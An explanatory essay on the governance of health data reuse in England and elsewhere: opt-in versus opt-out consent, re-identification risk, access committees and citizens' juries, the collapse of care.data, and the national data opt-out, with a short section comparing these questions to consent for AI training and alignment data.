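# Public deliberation over health data reuse as a model for governing AI training data

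## Health data reuse, opt-outs and public deliberation: the background

Secondary use means using health records for anything other than the care of the person they describe, such as research, planning or product development. Patients gave the information to get treated, and they usually do not know about the later uses. For more than a decade, governments and health services have sought acceptable terms for these uses. They have let individuals opt out, appointed committees to vet requests for data, and asked small groups of citizens to study the question and give advice. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have since faced a similar problem on a larger scale, because their systems learn from text, images and records that millions of people produced for other reasons.

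### What a health record holds

In England, a patient's general practice (family doctor) record contains prescriptions, allergies, vaccinations, diagnoses, test results, appointment notes and hospital letters, according to the National Health Service (NHS) in *What's in your GP record*. NHS England (2016) also lists lifestyle information. Patients told their doctors much of this in private.

Hospital records contain less conversation and more codes. According to NHS Digital's *Hospital Episode Statistics*, the national collection for England holds over 1 billion records of admissions, outpatient appointments and emergency visits. For each admitted patient, it includes diagnoses and operations, age group, gender, ethnicity, admission and discharge dates, and the area where the patient lives. Hospitals send in the data to get paid, as the catalogue entry *Hospital Episode Statistics (HES)*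 (2011) explains, and the data are used for research afterwards.

### Why researchers often do not ask

Informed consent is the default in medical research. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code of research ethics, requires physicians to seek it before reusing identifiable data, unless consent would be impossible or impractical to obtain and an ethics committee approves the exception. *When is it impractical to ask informed consent?* (Laurijssen, van der Graaf and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 42 articles and found four meanings of "impractical". Asking might demand too much of the researchers, spoil the results, harm the participant, or be meaningless to the participant. Laurijssen and colleagues accept that some people are untraceable and that asking can do harm. They are much less willing to excuse researchers who merely find it hard to ask, because they think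 researchers have a duty to build systems that make asking possible.

Until 2020, Radboud university hospital in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, had an opt-out, a rule under which an organisation uses a person's data unless that person refuses. It then moved new patients to an opt-in, under which it uses the data only if the person agrees. Lutomski and Manders (2024), in *From opt-out to opt-in consent for secondary use of medical data*, followed 101,437 patients through the new system: 65.3% agreed, 7.9% declined, and 26.8% never answered. Silence was most common among the oldest patients, and more common among those born abroad than among the Dutch-born. It mostly did not mean refusal. Early in the study, staff telephoned people who had not answered, and 316 agreed while 47 declined. Silence had also been a poor guide to patients' wishes under the opt-out, and probably a worse one, because an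 internal check had found that about nine in ten patients did not know of the reuse and so did not know they could object to it.

The amount of data lost under opt-in varies widely. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) pooled 15 studies and found an average consent rate of 84% under opt-in. In the one study that tried both procedures, the rates were 21% under opt-in and 95.6% under opt-out. Only two of the 15 studies used an opt-out, so evidence comparing the two is limited. Researchers worry more about who is missing. People who opted in were more often male, better educated and better off, so a study of them can mislead about everyone else. Asking for consent also costs money. *Ethical issues in implementation research* cites a Canadian disease register that spent a quarter of its budget on consent and reached 50.6% participation.

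*In Defence of informed consent for health record research* (Ploug, 2020) argues for keeping the consent requirement despite these difficulties. Defenders of reuse without consent often appeal to a duty of easy rescue, the duty to help others when doing so takes little effort. Ploug replies that no version of that duty obliges a person to take part in this particular research, and also rejects the arguments that reuse does no harm and that consent biases the sample. The central question is whether a small burden on each patient, multiplied by millions, can outweigh each patient's entitlement to decide.

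The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets member states permit health research without consent if they provide "suitable and specific measures" to protect people, but it barely specifies what those measures are. In *Specific measures for data-intensive health research without consent*, Smit, Mostert and colleagues (2023) searched 13 guidelines and 26 articles for such measures. The suggestions they found ranged from opt-outs and coded data to ethics committees and public engagement, and many were vague. Social licence, or public acceptance of an activity, may be missing even where the activity is legal. *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records* (Tully, 2018) links its absence to failed national record schemes in England and Australia.

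### Why removing names may not hide a person

Researchers seldom need names, and usually receive pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and identifying numbers. Health bodies often call such data "de-identified", though someone can sometimes still trace a record to a person. The codes allow researchers to link records that belong to the same person. *Anonymising and sharing individual patient data* gives the example of a birth registry that receives no names or health insurance numbers but may have to keep an identifier for each mother, because without it nobody could follow her from one pregnancy to the next.

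Linking each patient's records also makes patients easier to identify. For example, a mother born in 1979 might have a record showing births on 4 March 2006, 20 September 2008 and 11 January 2012. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that the data includes 10,000 other women of her age with three children. If one in 300 of them had a first baby in the same week as she did, about 33 remain. If one in 100 of those also had a second baby in the same week as hers, the expected number of other matches falls to about 0.33, and the third date makes another match very unlikely. Her friends know all three birthdays, so any of them with access to the data could find her row and read the rest of it, including a psychiatric admission she never mentioned.

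In 2016 Australia's federal health department published 30 years of medical bills for 10% of the population, about 2.9 million people, with coded identities and every date shifted by up to two weeks. Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2017), in *Health Data in an Open World*, counted more than 55,000 mothers in the sample whose year of birth and dates of childbirth matched no other woman's. Shifting the dates by up to 28 days would still have left 30,000 of them unique. A 90-day shift would have left over 9,000 unique, while making many studies of pregnancy less accurate.

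Putting a name to a unique record requires outside information. Culnane and colleagues therefore searched for famous Australian mothers, using birth dates from Wikipedia and the news. Three of the 18 searches returned a single matching record, but because the data were a one-in-ten sample, an apparent match may be a different woman. According to a BMJ blog post, an academic researcher also used newspaper reports of vehicle accidents to re-identify people in a hospital discharge database.

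### One request for hospital records

Suppose a university team and a software company ask NHS England for the pseudonymised hospital records of every woman who gave birth in England over ten years, covering about six million births. They want to train a model that predicts which mothers will bleed dangerously after delivery, and the company hopes to sell it to hospitals. In data protection law, NHS England is the data controller, the body that decides why and how to use personal data and is responsible for that use. The affected public consists of the people whose data an organisation uses and the people the resulting system will be used on. Here that includes women who have yet to have a child as well as the women in the records.

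Nobody is going to write to several million mothers. What could stand in for their consent?

An opt-out lets a mother who dislikes the plan remove her record without having to persuade anyone or give a reason, which a committee cannot offer her. But she has to know the opt-out exists. It is often all-or-nothing, in which case she cannot allow the university to use her record while refusing the company. It also gives her no influence over the terms on which other people's records are shared. Refusal rates may also differ between groups. In Nijmegen, 25% of patients born in Morocco refused, compared with 8% of those born in the Netherlands. A model trained on the remaining records could work less well for the women who had opted out, and hospitals would still use it on them.

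An access committee reviews requests to use a dataset and either advises on them or decides them. It can examine this request in more detail than any patient has time to. When NHS England's Advisory Group for Data (2024) considered one project in March 2024, it supported the idea but suggested that the applicant produce a protocol justifying, among other things, the volume of data. For the birth records, a committee might ask why the team needs ten years of data rather than three, and whether the company's staff need access at all. It might recommend a secure data environment, also called a trusted research environment. This is a controlled computer system where approved researchers analyse records without taking them away. The committee would then have to consider whether the team may take out the finished model, which has learned from the records.

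The committee's power depends on how it is set up. Government guidance, the Department of Health and Social Care's *NHS England's protection of patient data* (2023), calls for an advisory group with published minutes and a majority of independent members, including lay people. The group advises, but NHS England's board keeps final responsibility. The guidance also calls for audits and a senior official who can stop data processing. If the team needed identifiable records, its request would go to the Confidentiality Advisory Group instead. That group is also advisory, and a regulator makes the decision for research, according to the Health Research Authority's *What is confidential patient information and why is it used?* The Health Research Authority also says the group may expect applicants to notify patients and offer them an opt-out, so the substitutes can overlap.

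None of this means that a committee represents the mothers. Fistein, who chairs the Advisory Group for Data, writes in *A new chapter for the Advisory Group for Data* (2026) that independent members bring their own expertise and represent no organisation. Some data holders have tried to involve the public more closely. *A public panel reviews applications and questions applicants* (Campbell, Whitehorn and colleagues, 2023) describes a panel of six, including study participants and NHS patients, that reviews requests from researchers. Other data holders have no committee. *FAIR, ethical, and coordinated data sharing for COVID-19 response* found that, among projects sharing individual-level COVID-19 data, 17 of 24 registries had a committee but only 6 of 18 platforms did.

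Public deliberation is a process in which a varied group of people hears evidence, questions experts, discusses and reaches recommendations. Unlike a survey, which collects the opinions people already have, it gives them time to form opinions together. One form is the citizens' jury, in which roughly 12 to 30 selected members of the public meet over several days to answer a set question. *Research data use in a digital society* (McGrail, Teng and colleagues, 2024) reports on a public deliberation in British Columbia about linking public and private data. The organisers wrote to 10,000 random households, drew 29 people from the nearly 300 who were willing and eligible, and paid them for four days' work over two weekends. Participants heard from an industry executive, a privacy specialist, a civil liberties lawyer and a researcher. They then drafted 17 conclusions, voted on each and gave reasons,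 so that officials could see where the group had stayed divided.

A jury on the birth records could consider questions that an opt-out cannot address, such as whether the company may profit and what the NHS should get in return. It might approve the use on condition that NHS hospitals pay only the cost price. But it cannot remove an individual objector's record, and 25 people are a small sample of a country. The organisers also choose the question. *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods* (Frost, Aquino and colleagues, 2026) concedes that no process is wholly free of framing bias, and treats a commitment by decision-makers to respond as a mark of quality. Without that commitment, NHS England could disregard the jury's conclusions and proceed as planned.

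### How AI models use people's data

The birth model would learn from tables of hospital codes, while a chatbot starts from far more data. Pretraining data is the very large body of text, images or records from which an AI model first learns. When the data is text, a program has the model predict the next fragment of a word in a passage, compares the prediction with what the writer wrote, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve later predictions. After trillions of fragments, the model can continue almost any text. The method also works on patient records, with the model predicting the next diagnosis or admission instead of the next word fragment.

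After this stage, a model does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests. Developers change that with alignment data, which consists of the ratings, comparisons, examples and written principles used to shape how a trained model behaves. In one common procedure, a paid rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a separate model to predict what raters prefer, then adjusts the main model until its answers score well. Some developers have an AI model make the comparisons, following a written list of principles.

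Developers rarely ask permission from the people whose data they use for pretraining. The data can include billions of web pages, many of which name no author or describe someone who did not write them. Like epidemiologists, developers can argue that asking everyone is impractical, but they don't normally need an ethics committee to agree. Refusal is also hard to honour once a model has been trained. A hospital can delete a row from a table, but a model trained on that row has absorbed it into a vast set of numbers. The dependable remedy is to retrain the model without it, which is far too expensive to do for every objector.

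Raters, by contrast, know that they are producing training data and are paid for it. They agreed to do a job, following instructions that the company wrote. The people the model will affect usually have no say in those instructions or in the principles. The large number of people affected is a poor explanation for this, because a jury could read a list of principles in an afternoon. Companies have mostly treated the choice of instructions and principles as product design.

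### Five questions for any arrangement

The same five questions apply to a hospital's opt-out and to an AI company's consultation.

1. Do people know? Publishing a notice is one thing, and people having seen it is another.
2. Can they refuse, and does refusal take effect? It may come too late for copies that others already hold, or for a model that has finished training.
3. Do they help set the terms? That means having a say over purposes, users and conditions while these are still open.
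4. Must anyone answer or obey them? A duty to reply in public with reasons is weaker than a duty to comply, and many exercises carry neither.
5. Can use be checked and stopped? Somebody outside the project has to be able to see what is happening to the data, and somebody has to have the authority to halt it.

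## care.data, England's cancelled patient database (2013–2016)

By 2013 the NHS had been collecting data on every hospital admission in England for more than twenty years, but it had nothing similar for general practice. A researcher could see from the hospital data that a man had had a heart attack, but not his earlier blood pressure or whether his GP had prescribed anything for it. care.data was NHS England's plan to fill that gap. Every month, software would copy coded entries from GP records to the Health and Social Care Information Centre (HSCIC), the public body that already held the hospital data and later became NHS Digital. HSCIC would link each patient's GP and hospital records and supply the result to approved users, including researchers, health service planners and companies.

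*Care.data and access to UK health records*, by Presser, Hruskova and colleagues, reports that the entries would have covered diagnoses, prescriptions, vaccinations, referrals and measurements such as cholesterol. NHS England left out handwritten notes and some sensitive subjects, including HIV, abortion, IVF and abuse. Each record would still have reached HSCIC with the patient's NHS number, date of birth, postcode and gender, which HSCIC needed to link records.

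The Health and Social Care Act 2012 allowed HSCIC to require practices to hand over identifiable information without asking patients. *The social licence for research* (Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods, 2015) lists the programme's six official aims. Five concerned better and more accountable care, and the sixth was economic growth, through "making England the default location for world-class health services research". At first patients could not refuse. *Dissenting from care.data* (Vezyridis and Timmons) reports that NHS England and HSCIC agreed to respect objections only after a review of how the health service handled information.

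### From posters to leaflets

medConfidential's *What actually happened with care.data* reports that NHS England first thought a poster in each surgery would be enough notice. Privacy activists founded medConfidential, a campaign group, in 2013 in response to the programme, and its account is openly hostile. It reports that the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, rejected the posters as unfair to patients. In August 2013 GPs received a letter giving them eight weeks to inform their patients before data extraction began. The GPs protested, and in October NHS England announced a £2 million publicity campaign.

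The main part of the campaign was a leaflet called *Better information means better care*, which the Royal Mail delivered in January 2014. Presser and colleagues put the number of homes at 26.5 million, while *The care.data consensus* (Hays and Daker-White, 2015) gives 22 million. The leaflet was unaddressed, so people who had told the Royal Mail to stop unaddressed mail did not get one, although the Information Commissioner later described it as having gone to all households. Those people may well have cared about privacy more than most. In other homes the leaflet arrived inside takeaway menus.

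Readers who objected had to speak to their GP practice, because NHS England had not included an opt-out form. The leaflet mentioned the name care.data only when directing people to a website. Carter and colleagues point out that it explained the benefits but not the risks, although HSCIC had acknowledged a small risk that someone could re-identify patients. An independent oversight panel advised NHS England that the leaflet was not fit for purpose, but it was already at the printers.

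In February 2014 the polling firm ICM asked 860 adults for the BBC whether they remembered receiving the leaflet, and 29% did.

### The pause and the insurers

NHS England halted the programme before it had taken any GP data. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, dates the decision to 18 February 2014, and Hays and Daker-White date the public statement to the following day. In the statement, Tim Kelsey, the NHS England director behind care.data, postponed the first extraction from April to the autumn. The delay was officially meant to allow more time to explain the benefits, the safeguards and how to opt out. Kelsey acknowledged that the programme was close to "a crisis in public trust".

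That month the public also learned that actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers, had used NHS hospital data in a report on pricing health insurance. The data had come from HSCIC's predecessor, the NHS Information Centre. According to medConfidential, officials had promised 48 hours earlier that insurers would never use GP data, and that GP data would be as safe as the hospital data.

medConfidential places this revelation before the pause and treats it as a cause. The order was probably the reverse. In the tweets that Hays and Daker-White collected, talk of insurers is concentrated in a batch captured on 24 February, several days after Kelsey's announcement. If so, the insurers story helps to explain why care.data never recovered, and does little to explain why NHS England stopped it in the first place.

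In *Review of data releases by the NHS Information Centre*, Partridge (2014) describes a "wide misunderstanding" that insurers could easily obtain personal medical records. HSCIC's predecessor normally removed names and addresses, and an actuary pricing policies needs figures for groups of people rather than one customer's history. But many people objected to insurers having the data at all, and they were right that insurers had it. Partridge also found that three reinsurance companies, which insure the insurers, held agreements allowing them to keep using NHS data until 2015 or 2016. He had HSCIC's chief executive write to ask them to delete it.

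In March newspapers also reported that a management consultancy had obtained the entire hospital dataset. The government responded through the Care Act 2014, which allowed HSCIC to release data only for the benefit of health and care. medConfidential objected that the Act's wording, which includes "the promotion of health", was loose enough to allow some marketing uses.

### The review of past releases

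HSCIC's board had asked Sir Nick Partridge, one of its non-executive directors, to examine every data release its predecessor made between April 2005 and March 2013. He counted 3,059 that carried some risk of identifying people. Universities received 879 of them, the Department of Health and the wider NHS 827, and private companies 588, or about one in five. In two cases nobody could establish who had received the data. Nine research studies were still receiving death records without the necessary legal approval, and HSCIC suspended them.

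The accountancy firm PwC did the detailed work in six weeks, testing about a tenth of the releases. PwC's *Data Release Review* (2014) covers seven releases by a contractor that handled requests for hospital data until 2009. PwC could not confirm that the proper committee had approved any of the seven. For the later period, it could confirm approval in 28 of 30 cases.

PwC saw no "significant or systemic failings" in these results, but the campaigners at medConfidential announced "systemic failures" on the day of publication, in *Patching HSCIC's holes* (2014). MPs called Partridge's report "devastating" and he apologised to them, according to The BMJ (2014). Partridge concluded that it was "not clear if data has been released for appropriate purposes in all cases", which seems the fairest reading. PwC had checked paperwork and did not ask recipients what they had received, whether they had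 used it as agreed or whether they had destroyed it afterwards, so it could neither find misuse of that kind nor rule it out.

Partridge also noted that no individual had ever complained of a breach of confidentiality, but this is weak reassurance because people cannot complain about a release they have never heard of. The Information Commissioner's Office gave somewhat better evidence in November 2014, when it told HSCIC that it had seen no sign of re-identification in the cases it had investigated (quoted in HSCIC's *Update on my recommendations for action*, 2014).

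One of Partridge's nine recommendations was that HSCIC should find a way to let outsiders work on data without sending it to them. The secure data environment is based on this idea.

### Two opt-outs, one of them not applied

Patients could register either or both of two opt-outs. A type 1 opt-out stopped the GP practice from sharing the patient's record, except where the patient's own care required it. A type 2 opt-out stopped HSCIC from passing on information it held from any part of the NHS, including hospitals, in a form that identified the patient.

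NHS England issued no standard form, so practices wrote their own. Vezyridis and Timmons downloaded 130 from practice websites, removed the duplicates and compared the remaining 100. Eighty-one offered the two objections separately, while 15 offered a single choice that merged them. Each objection appeared in more than 40 wordings, and some differed in substance. On one common form, patients agreed that HSCIC could share identifiable information within the NHS but not beyond it. On another, they said that their confidential data must not leave HSCIC at all. Only 26 forms told patients that opting out would not affect their care. The sample is small, and practices may have explained more elsewhere on their websites. Still, two patients with the same wishes could easily have registered different objections.

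The type 2 opt-out was also narrower than many people would have assumed. It did not cover data that counted as anonymised, and HSCIC treated much of its hospital data as anonymised once it had removed the names. But Partridge had told patients that the data released under sharing agreements was "not anonymised". medConfidential complained to the regulator about this in 2016, as the Information Commissioner's Office's *Complaint about objections to dissemination of data from the HSCIC* (2016) records. Someone who opted out because they were angry about data going to insurers may therefore not have stopped similar releases.

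HSCIC's *Care Information Choices, England* (2016) reports that 2.2% of the more than 56 million patients it covers had a type 2 opt-out in April 2016, which is roughly 1.2 million people. For type 1, HSCIC's *Care Information Choices, May 2016* (2016) counts 1,461,877 opt-out codes in GP records. A patient who had moved practice might be counted twice, and HSCIC had no way to remove the duplicates. The two totals can't be added together because many people had both types of opt-out.

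For more than two years HSCIC did not apply the type 2 objections and went on releasing data about people who had registered them. An objection registered in January 2014 would have had no effect on how HSCIC treated that person's hospital records until the spring of 2016. HSCIC admitted the failure in an undertaking to the Information Commissioner dated 19 April 2016, reproduced in its *Health and Social Care Information Centre Board* (2016), and attributed it to "legal and technological reasons". Part of the difficulty was that the objection, taken literally, could have stopped HSCIC from passing on the details that screening programmes need to invite patients.

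The undertaking gives the number affected as about 700,000, well below the 1.2 million in the statistics for the same month. The lower figure is probably old, since Pulse had reported an HSCIC estimate of 700,000 the previous May. HSCIC had informed the people affected only through a notice on its website.

The Commissioner found that HSCIC had broken data protection law by handling data unfairly, in ways patients could not reasonably expect. To avoid formal enforcement, HSCIC promised to apply the objections from then on. It also promised to tell everyone who had received data since January 2014 that their files might include people who had opted out, and to ask them to delete those files where possible and accept corrected ones. The undertaking states that deletion might not be possible once a recipient had used the data in a study.

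The health secretary's accompanying instruction took effect on 29 April 2016 and listed exceptions, including the national cancer register, official statistics and any release with an "overriding public interest". The health minister Doyle-Price (2018) told Parliament in *Written Statements* that a fault in one supplier's GP software had still kept another 150,000 objections from reaching the national body, which did not apply them until June 2018.

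### Pathfinders, the Caldicott review and closure

During the pause, NHS England tried to start again on a smaller scale. It created an advisory group, which included critics, two months after the launch. In October 2014 it chose four "pathfinder" areas (Leeds, Somerset, West Hampshire, and Blackburn with Darwen), which together had 265 practices and about 2 million patients. It planned to write to each patient there by name and enclose an opt-out form, as critics had wanted from the beginning. The start date slipped to the summer of 2015 and then to September. No practice sent any data. By medConfidential's account, NHS England abolished the advisory group that October and replaced it with a board that met once.

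In September 2015 the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, asked Dame Fiona Caldicott to review data security and consent. Caldicott held the new post of National Data Guardian, an independent adviser on the use of patient information. Her report, published on 6 July 2016, proposed ten security standards and a simpler opt-out, and NHS England closed care.data the same day. The ministerial statement, in Hansard's *Written Statements* (2016), gives a technical reason why the government should reconsider the programme, which is that Caldicott's model of consent went further than the one planned for care.data. The statement does not mention the leaflets, the insurers or the unapplied objections. It also says the government remained "absolutely committed" to sharing data. The government introduced a new national opt-out in 2018 and attempted another collection of GP records in 2021.

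### Why patients objected

The simplest explanation for care.data's failure is that NHS England communicated badly. In an assessment published by Understanding Patient Data (2018), an organisation that explains uses of health data to the public, a former member of the advisory group attributes the failure mainly to a poor communications strategy, together with an unclear opt-out and weak governance. NHS England seems to have largely agreed, since it used the pause to work on its message and planned to test letters, emails and texts in the pathfinder areas.

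The Twitter study offers plenty of support for this view. Hays and Daker-White gathered 9,895 public tweets with the hashtag #caredata from 17 February to 7 March 2014. After removing retweets and spam, they had 3,537 tweets by 904 people. One researcher labelled the points raised in each tweet, and the other revised the labels and grouped them into 50 sub-themes under nine headings, such as trust, private companies and GPs' concerns. They found almost universal agreement, among both supporters and opponents, that the publicity had been seriously flawed.

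The study's software missed about a third of the period. One person wrote 307 of the tweets, and the sample excluded people who had never heard of care.data. Hays and Daker-White chose not to count how many tweets fell under each theme, so their results show the range of objections but not how common each one was.

Many of the same tweeters doubted that better publicity would have been enough. One compared the plan to explain care.data more clearly to putting lipstick on a pig. People grew angrier as they learned how the NHS had been handling hospital data, which suggests that poor communication was not the whole problem. A citizen interviewed by Vezyridis and Timmons in *Resisting big data exploitations in public healthcare* recalled public outrage when the NHS explained that it had been doing this for 25 years. An honest leaflet would have had to include the same information. Understanding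 Patient Data partly agrees, naming worries about who had access to data as a key reason for the pause.

Care.data was lawful, but Carter and colleagues argue that it lacked a social licence. Sociologists have used the term for the freedom that society allows a profession, and others for the local approval that a mining company needs in addition to its permits. People who join medical studies seldom read the consent form closely. They rely on signs that the researchers are trustworthy and that the work will do some good. Carter and colleagues think that if patients had seen such signs, their lack of detailed knowledge "might have mattered little". Instead, patients got something that looked like junk mail, a change in how their GP handled their confidential information, and a list of aims that presented medical research as a route to economic growth.

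The lack of a social licence explains more than poor communication does, and it fits the Nijmegen hospital, where an opt-out ran for years with most patients unaware of it. But this explanation is hard to test, because nobody measured the social licence before the launch. Carter and colleagues infer its absence from the protests, then use that absence to explain the protests. In 2006 the Academy of Medical Sciences had argued just as confidently that the public would accept freer use of records than regulators allowed. Carter and colleagues also compare care.data with a Scottish data-linking programme that based its rules on public engagement, without new legislation. This is only one case, and the two programmes differed in other ways too.

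Vezyridis and Timmons put more weight on commerce and power. In 2016 they interviewed nine citizens who had opted out or campaigned against care.data, along with seven GPs and eleven researchers who used health records. None of them rejected the scientific value of the data. The citizens generally saw opting out as a way to protect the NHS as well as themselves, and some said they would opt back in if the terms improved. They objected less to profit itself than to companies profiting from public records in secret while patients had no say and the NHS got nothing in return.

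Vezyridis and Timmons recruited these citizens partly through the #caredata hashtag, and the interviewees were older and better educated than average. The interviews are good evidence of what committed opponents thought, but not of why more than a million people opted out. Later citizens' juries asked people more typical of the public about commercial use.

### Why doctors objected

GPs were protesting by the autumn of 2013, months before the leaflets went out and before anyone was talking about actuaries, so neither can have started their revolt. GPs were also better informed than their patients. In a January 2014 survey of 400 GPs, 41% said they would opt out their own records and another 16% were undecided. By comparison, 2.2% of patients registered a type 2 objection. The comparison is loose because answering a survey takes less effort than filling in a form, but it is hard to attribute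 a gap that size to GPs not having had the benefits explained to them.

GPs objected partly on legal grounds. A practice is the data controller for its patients' records, so the Data Protection Act required it to tell patients about any new use. The Health and Social Care Act required it to hand the records over, but a GP who did so before patients knew risked legal action from them. NHS England had also left GPs to inform millions of people without extra money or time. Some local GP committees considered a boycott.

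In July 2014 the annual meeting of the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, voted for a halt to care.data, citing confidentiality, loss of trust, unclear purposes, commercial use and the opt-out design. Presser and colleagues report that hospital consultants in the BMA tended to favour centralised data, while its GP committee was firmly against it. Consultants had read the same news about insurers and received the same leaflet as GPs, but their hospitals had been sending in data for decades. GPs were now being told to give up records that they regarded as part of a private relationship with each patient.

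Of the three explanations, only the social licence argument makes this central, since Carter and colleagues name the break in the GP's traditional role as one of their three causes. The argument also covers patients. Some people on Twitter feared that patients, especially those with mental health problems, would stop confiding in their doctors. The argument still needs to include the conflict between the two laws, which turned the GPs' unease into talk of a boycott.

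NHS England had consulted the profession's leaders. Understanding Patient Data recalls high-level talks with the BMA and the Royal College of GPs, whose support disappeared once the details came out. Individual practices could not decline to take part, though they could help patients opt out one at a time.

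## The national data opt-out in England (2018–2026)

The national data opt-out came into force on 25 May 2018. Dame Fiona Caldicott had proposed this simpler opt-out when care.data closed. A patient can register it online, by phone or through the NHS app, usually without involving a GP. It lasts until the patient changes it and still applies after death. NHS Digital converted the old type 2 objections automatically, so about 1.6 million people were opted out from the start.

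### What the opt-out stops

The NHS tells patients that the opt-out keeps their confidential information out of research and planning, but the rule that staff apply is narrower. NHS Digital's *Understanding the national data opt-out* sets out a ten-step test, which depends mostly on the legal basis for releasing the data. Health bodies owe patients a duty of confidentiality, which section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006 allows to be lifted for a particular project after the Confidentiality Advisory Group has considered it. Before a release that relies on section 251 approval, the data controller must remove the whole record of anyone who has opted out, and "it is only in these cases where opt-outs apply".

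The opt-out leaves the following untouched:

- The patient's own care, which includes screening, vaccination and electronic prescriptions.
- Studies that the patient has explicitly agreed to join.
- Releases that a law requires, including data that NHS Digital orders other bodies to send it.
- Work to control infectious disease and other public health risks.
- Releases that a data controller judges to be in the overriding public interest.
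- Data classed as anonymous.
- Specific exemptions, such as the national disease registers, patient surveys and the checking of invoices.
- Anything a data controller released before the patient opted out.

The type 2 opt-out had the same exception for anonymous data. According to NHS Digital's *What are national data opt-outs?*, the exception can include de-identified records of individual patients, provided that contracts and access controls make re-identification a remote risk. Take the university team and software company that wanted the records of six million births. If NHS England treats the coded records as anonymous, a mother who has opted out stays in the dataset. If the team asks for identifiable records under section 251, NHS England has to remove her. It also has to remove her baby's record if her NHS number appears there, under the rule on shared records in NHS Digital's *When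 does a national data opt-out apply?*

Researchers and campaigners disagree about how much the opt-out covers in practice. In *NHS national data opt-outs* (2024), Tazare, Henderson and colleagues describe it as applying to most planning and research, including some de-identified datasets. The campaign group medConfidential claimed in *Collecting GP data* (2021) that NHS Digital respected the opt-out about 20% of the time, based on NHS Digital's own release registers. The written rules fit medConfidential's account better, though the exact percentage is uncertain.

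The type 1 opt-out, which patients register with their GP practice, also survived the 2018 reform. It stops data from leaving the practice for a national body, whereas the national opt-out limits what such a body may pass on. In 2014, one form covered both choices for a whole family. medConfidential complains in *Opt out rates over time* (2026) that after 2018 a parent needed a form for the GP, a separate online registration for each person over 13, and another paper form for younger children.

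### The 2021 plan to collect GP records

On 12 May 2021 the government announced General Practice Data for Planning and Research, a plan for NHS Digital to gather the coded GP records of patients in England into one pseudonymised database, starting on 1 July. Patients had six weeks, until 23 June, to opt out of the collection.

Only the GP-level opt-out would have kept a record out of the database. The national opt-out would have stopped NHS Digital from sharing identifiable data for research and planning, but not from collecting it. medConfidential warned that if a patient registered a GP-level opt-out after the uploads began, NHS Digital would keep the medical history it had already collected.

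Campaigners urged people to opt out, and the national total rose by 1.34 million in June. Tazare and colleagues calculate that the opt-out rate rose from 2.77% of registered patients to 4.97% that month, and to 5.39% by November. Nobody knows how many people also registered the GP-level opt-out, which was the one that would have worked. The health minister Bethell (2021) said in *Medical Records*, a written answer to Parliament, that the government held no central count of GP-level opt-outs.

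medConfidential has since compared the figures that do exist. GP-level opt-outs covered 2.59% of patients in 2016 and 3.3%, or 2.0 million people, in March 2025. The campaigners blame the health service for directing patients only to the national opt-out. The two dates are nine years apart, so the comparison can't isolate the summer of 2021. It does set a rough limit, though. Even if all of the half a million or so extra GP-level opt-outs dated from that summer, about a million people must have registered only the national one, which would have let NHS Digital collect their GP records anyway.

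The protest still led ministers to delay the scheme. They first moved the start date to September. On 19 July the health minister Jo Churchill wrote to GPs to withdraw that date too, and set conditions for going ahead. NHS Digital would have to clear the backlog of opt-outs, have a secure data environment running, and be able to delete records it had already collected if a patient opted out later. The government would also have to run a campaign to tell patients about the scheme. On 20 July the Commons Health and Social Care Committee questioned Bethell and medConfidential's coordinator about the plan (*Oral evidence*, 2021). The committee's chair was Jeremy Hunt, who had commissioned Caldicott's review when he was health secretary.

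The promise to delete records addressed medConfidential's warning about late opt-outs. But even if all the conditions had been met, the national opt-out, which was the most widely used, would not have stopped the collection.

### Who opts out, and what that does to research

Tazare and colleagues used the official counts to describe who had opted out by the end of June 2021. The opt-out rate was higher among women (5.5%) than men (4.4%). It was highest among people in their thirties, at 6.4%, and lowest among children under ten, at 1.4%. Across areas, it ranged from 2.3% in Doncaster to 11.4% in Oldham, with no clear link to how deprived an area was.

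Part of the geographical variation probably comes from differences in how GP practices work. In 2019, 1% of practices accounted for 16% of all national opt-outs, according to *National Data Opt-Out updated figures* (2021) by the patients' group use MY data. medConfidential has found a similar concentration in GP-level opt-outs, and thinks the practices with high rates ask every new patient whether they want to opt out.

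Opt-outs shrink a dataset, which matters most for rare diseases. Tazare and colleagues imagine a study of 10 million adults designed to detect a rise in a rare cancer from 1 to 1.22 cases per 100,000 people a year. With everyone included, the study has an 80% chance of detecting the rise. That chance falls to 78% if 5% of people opt out at random, and to 71% if 20% do.

Bias is a separate problem, and a larger sample does not cure it. Suppose a share p of patients opt out. Let S be the average of some measure among those who stay and L the average among those who leave. Then:

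true average = (1 − p) × S + p × L

A researcher sees only S. Subtracting the true average from it gives the error:

error = S − true average = p × (S − L)

If 5% of patients opt out, and a disease affects 10% of those who stay in the data and 20% of those who opt out, the true rate is 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 20% = 10.5%. A researcher using the remaining records would find 10%, half a percentage point too low. That error is tolerable for planning a national service. With the same disease rates, the error would be 1.1 points in Oldham, where 11.4% opted out, and 2.5 points among the Moroccan-born patients in Nijmegen, a quarter of whom refused.

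Researchers cannot observe L in the formula, because the opt-out removes the records that would show how the patients who opted out differ. They can only calculate a range for the true rate. If 10% of the remaining patients have the disease and 5% of all patients have opted out, the true rate must lie between 9.5%, if none of those who opted out have it, and 14.5%, if all of them do.

Opt-outs can also create a false link between two conditions. As a hypothetical example, suppose anxiety and a rare cancer are unrelated, and that 5% of people with neither condition opt out, 10% of people with one of them, and 20% of people with both. Because people with both conditions are disproportionately missing from the remaining data, the odds of cancer appear about 6% lower for anxious people. Tazare and colleagues also found spurious associations when they simulated the same two conditions, but they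 acknowledge that nobody can calculate the size of the effect for a real study.

medConfidential takes that lack of evidence as a sign that opt-outs do no material harm, and says the case against them is always hypothetical. One of its examples is the national cancer registry, whose managers predicted disaster from the national opt-out and did not suffer it. But the disease registers are exempt from the national opt-out, so their survival proves little. Another example is the GP dataset that the NHS collected during the pandemic, on which researchers later trained an AI model called Foresight. That dataset honoured only the GP-level opt-out, so it can't show what the larger national one does. For whole-population averages the formula still favours medConfidential, because at 5% the gap between stayers and leavers has to be very wide before the error matters. Studies of one town or one small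 group are less safe.

### The Federated Data Platform

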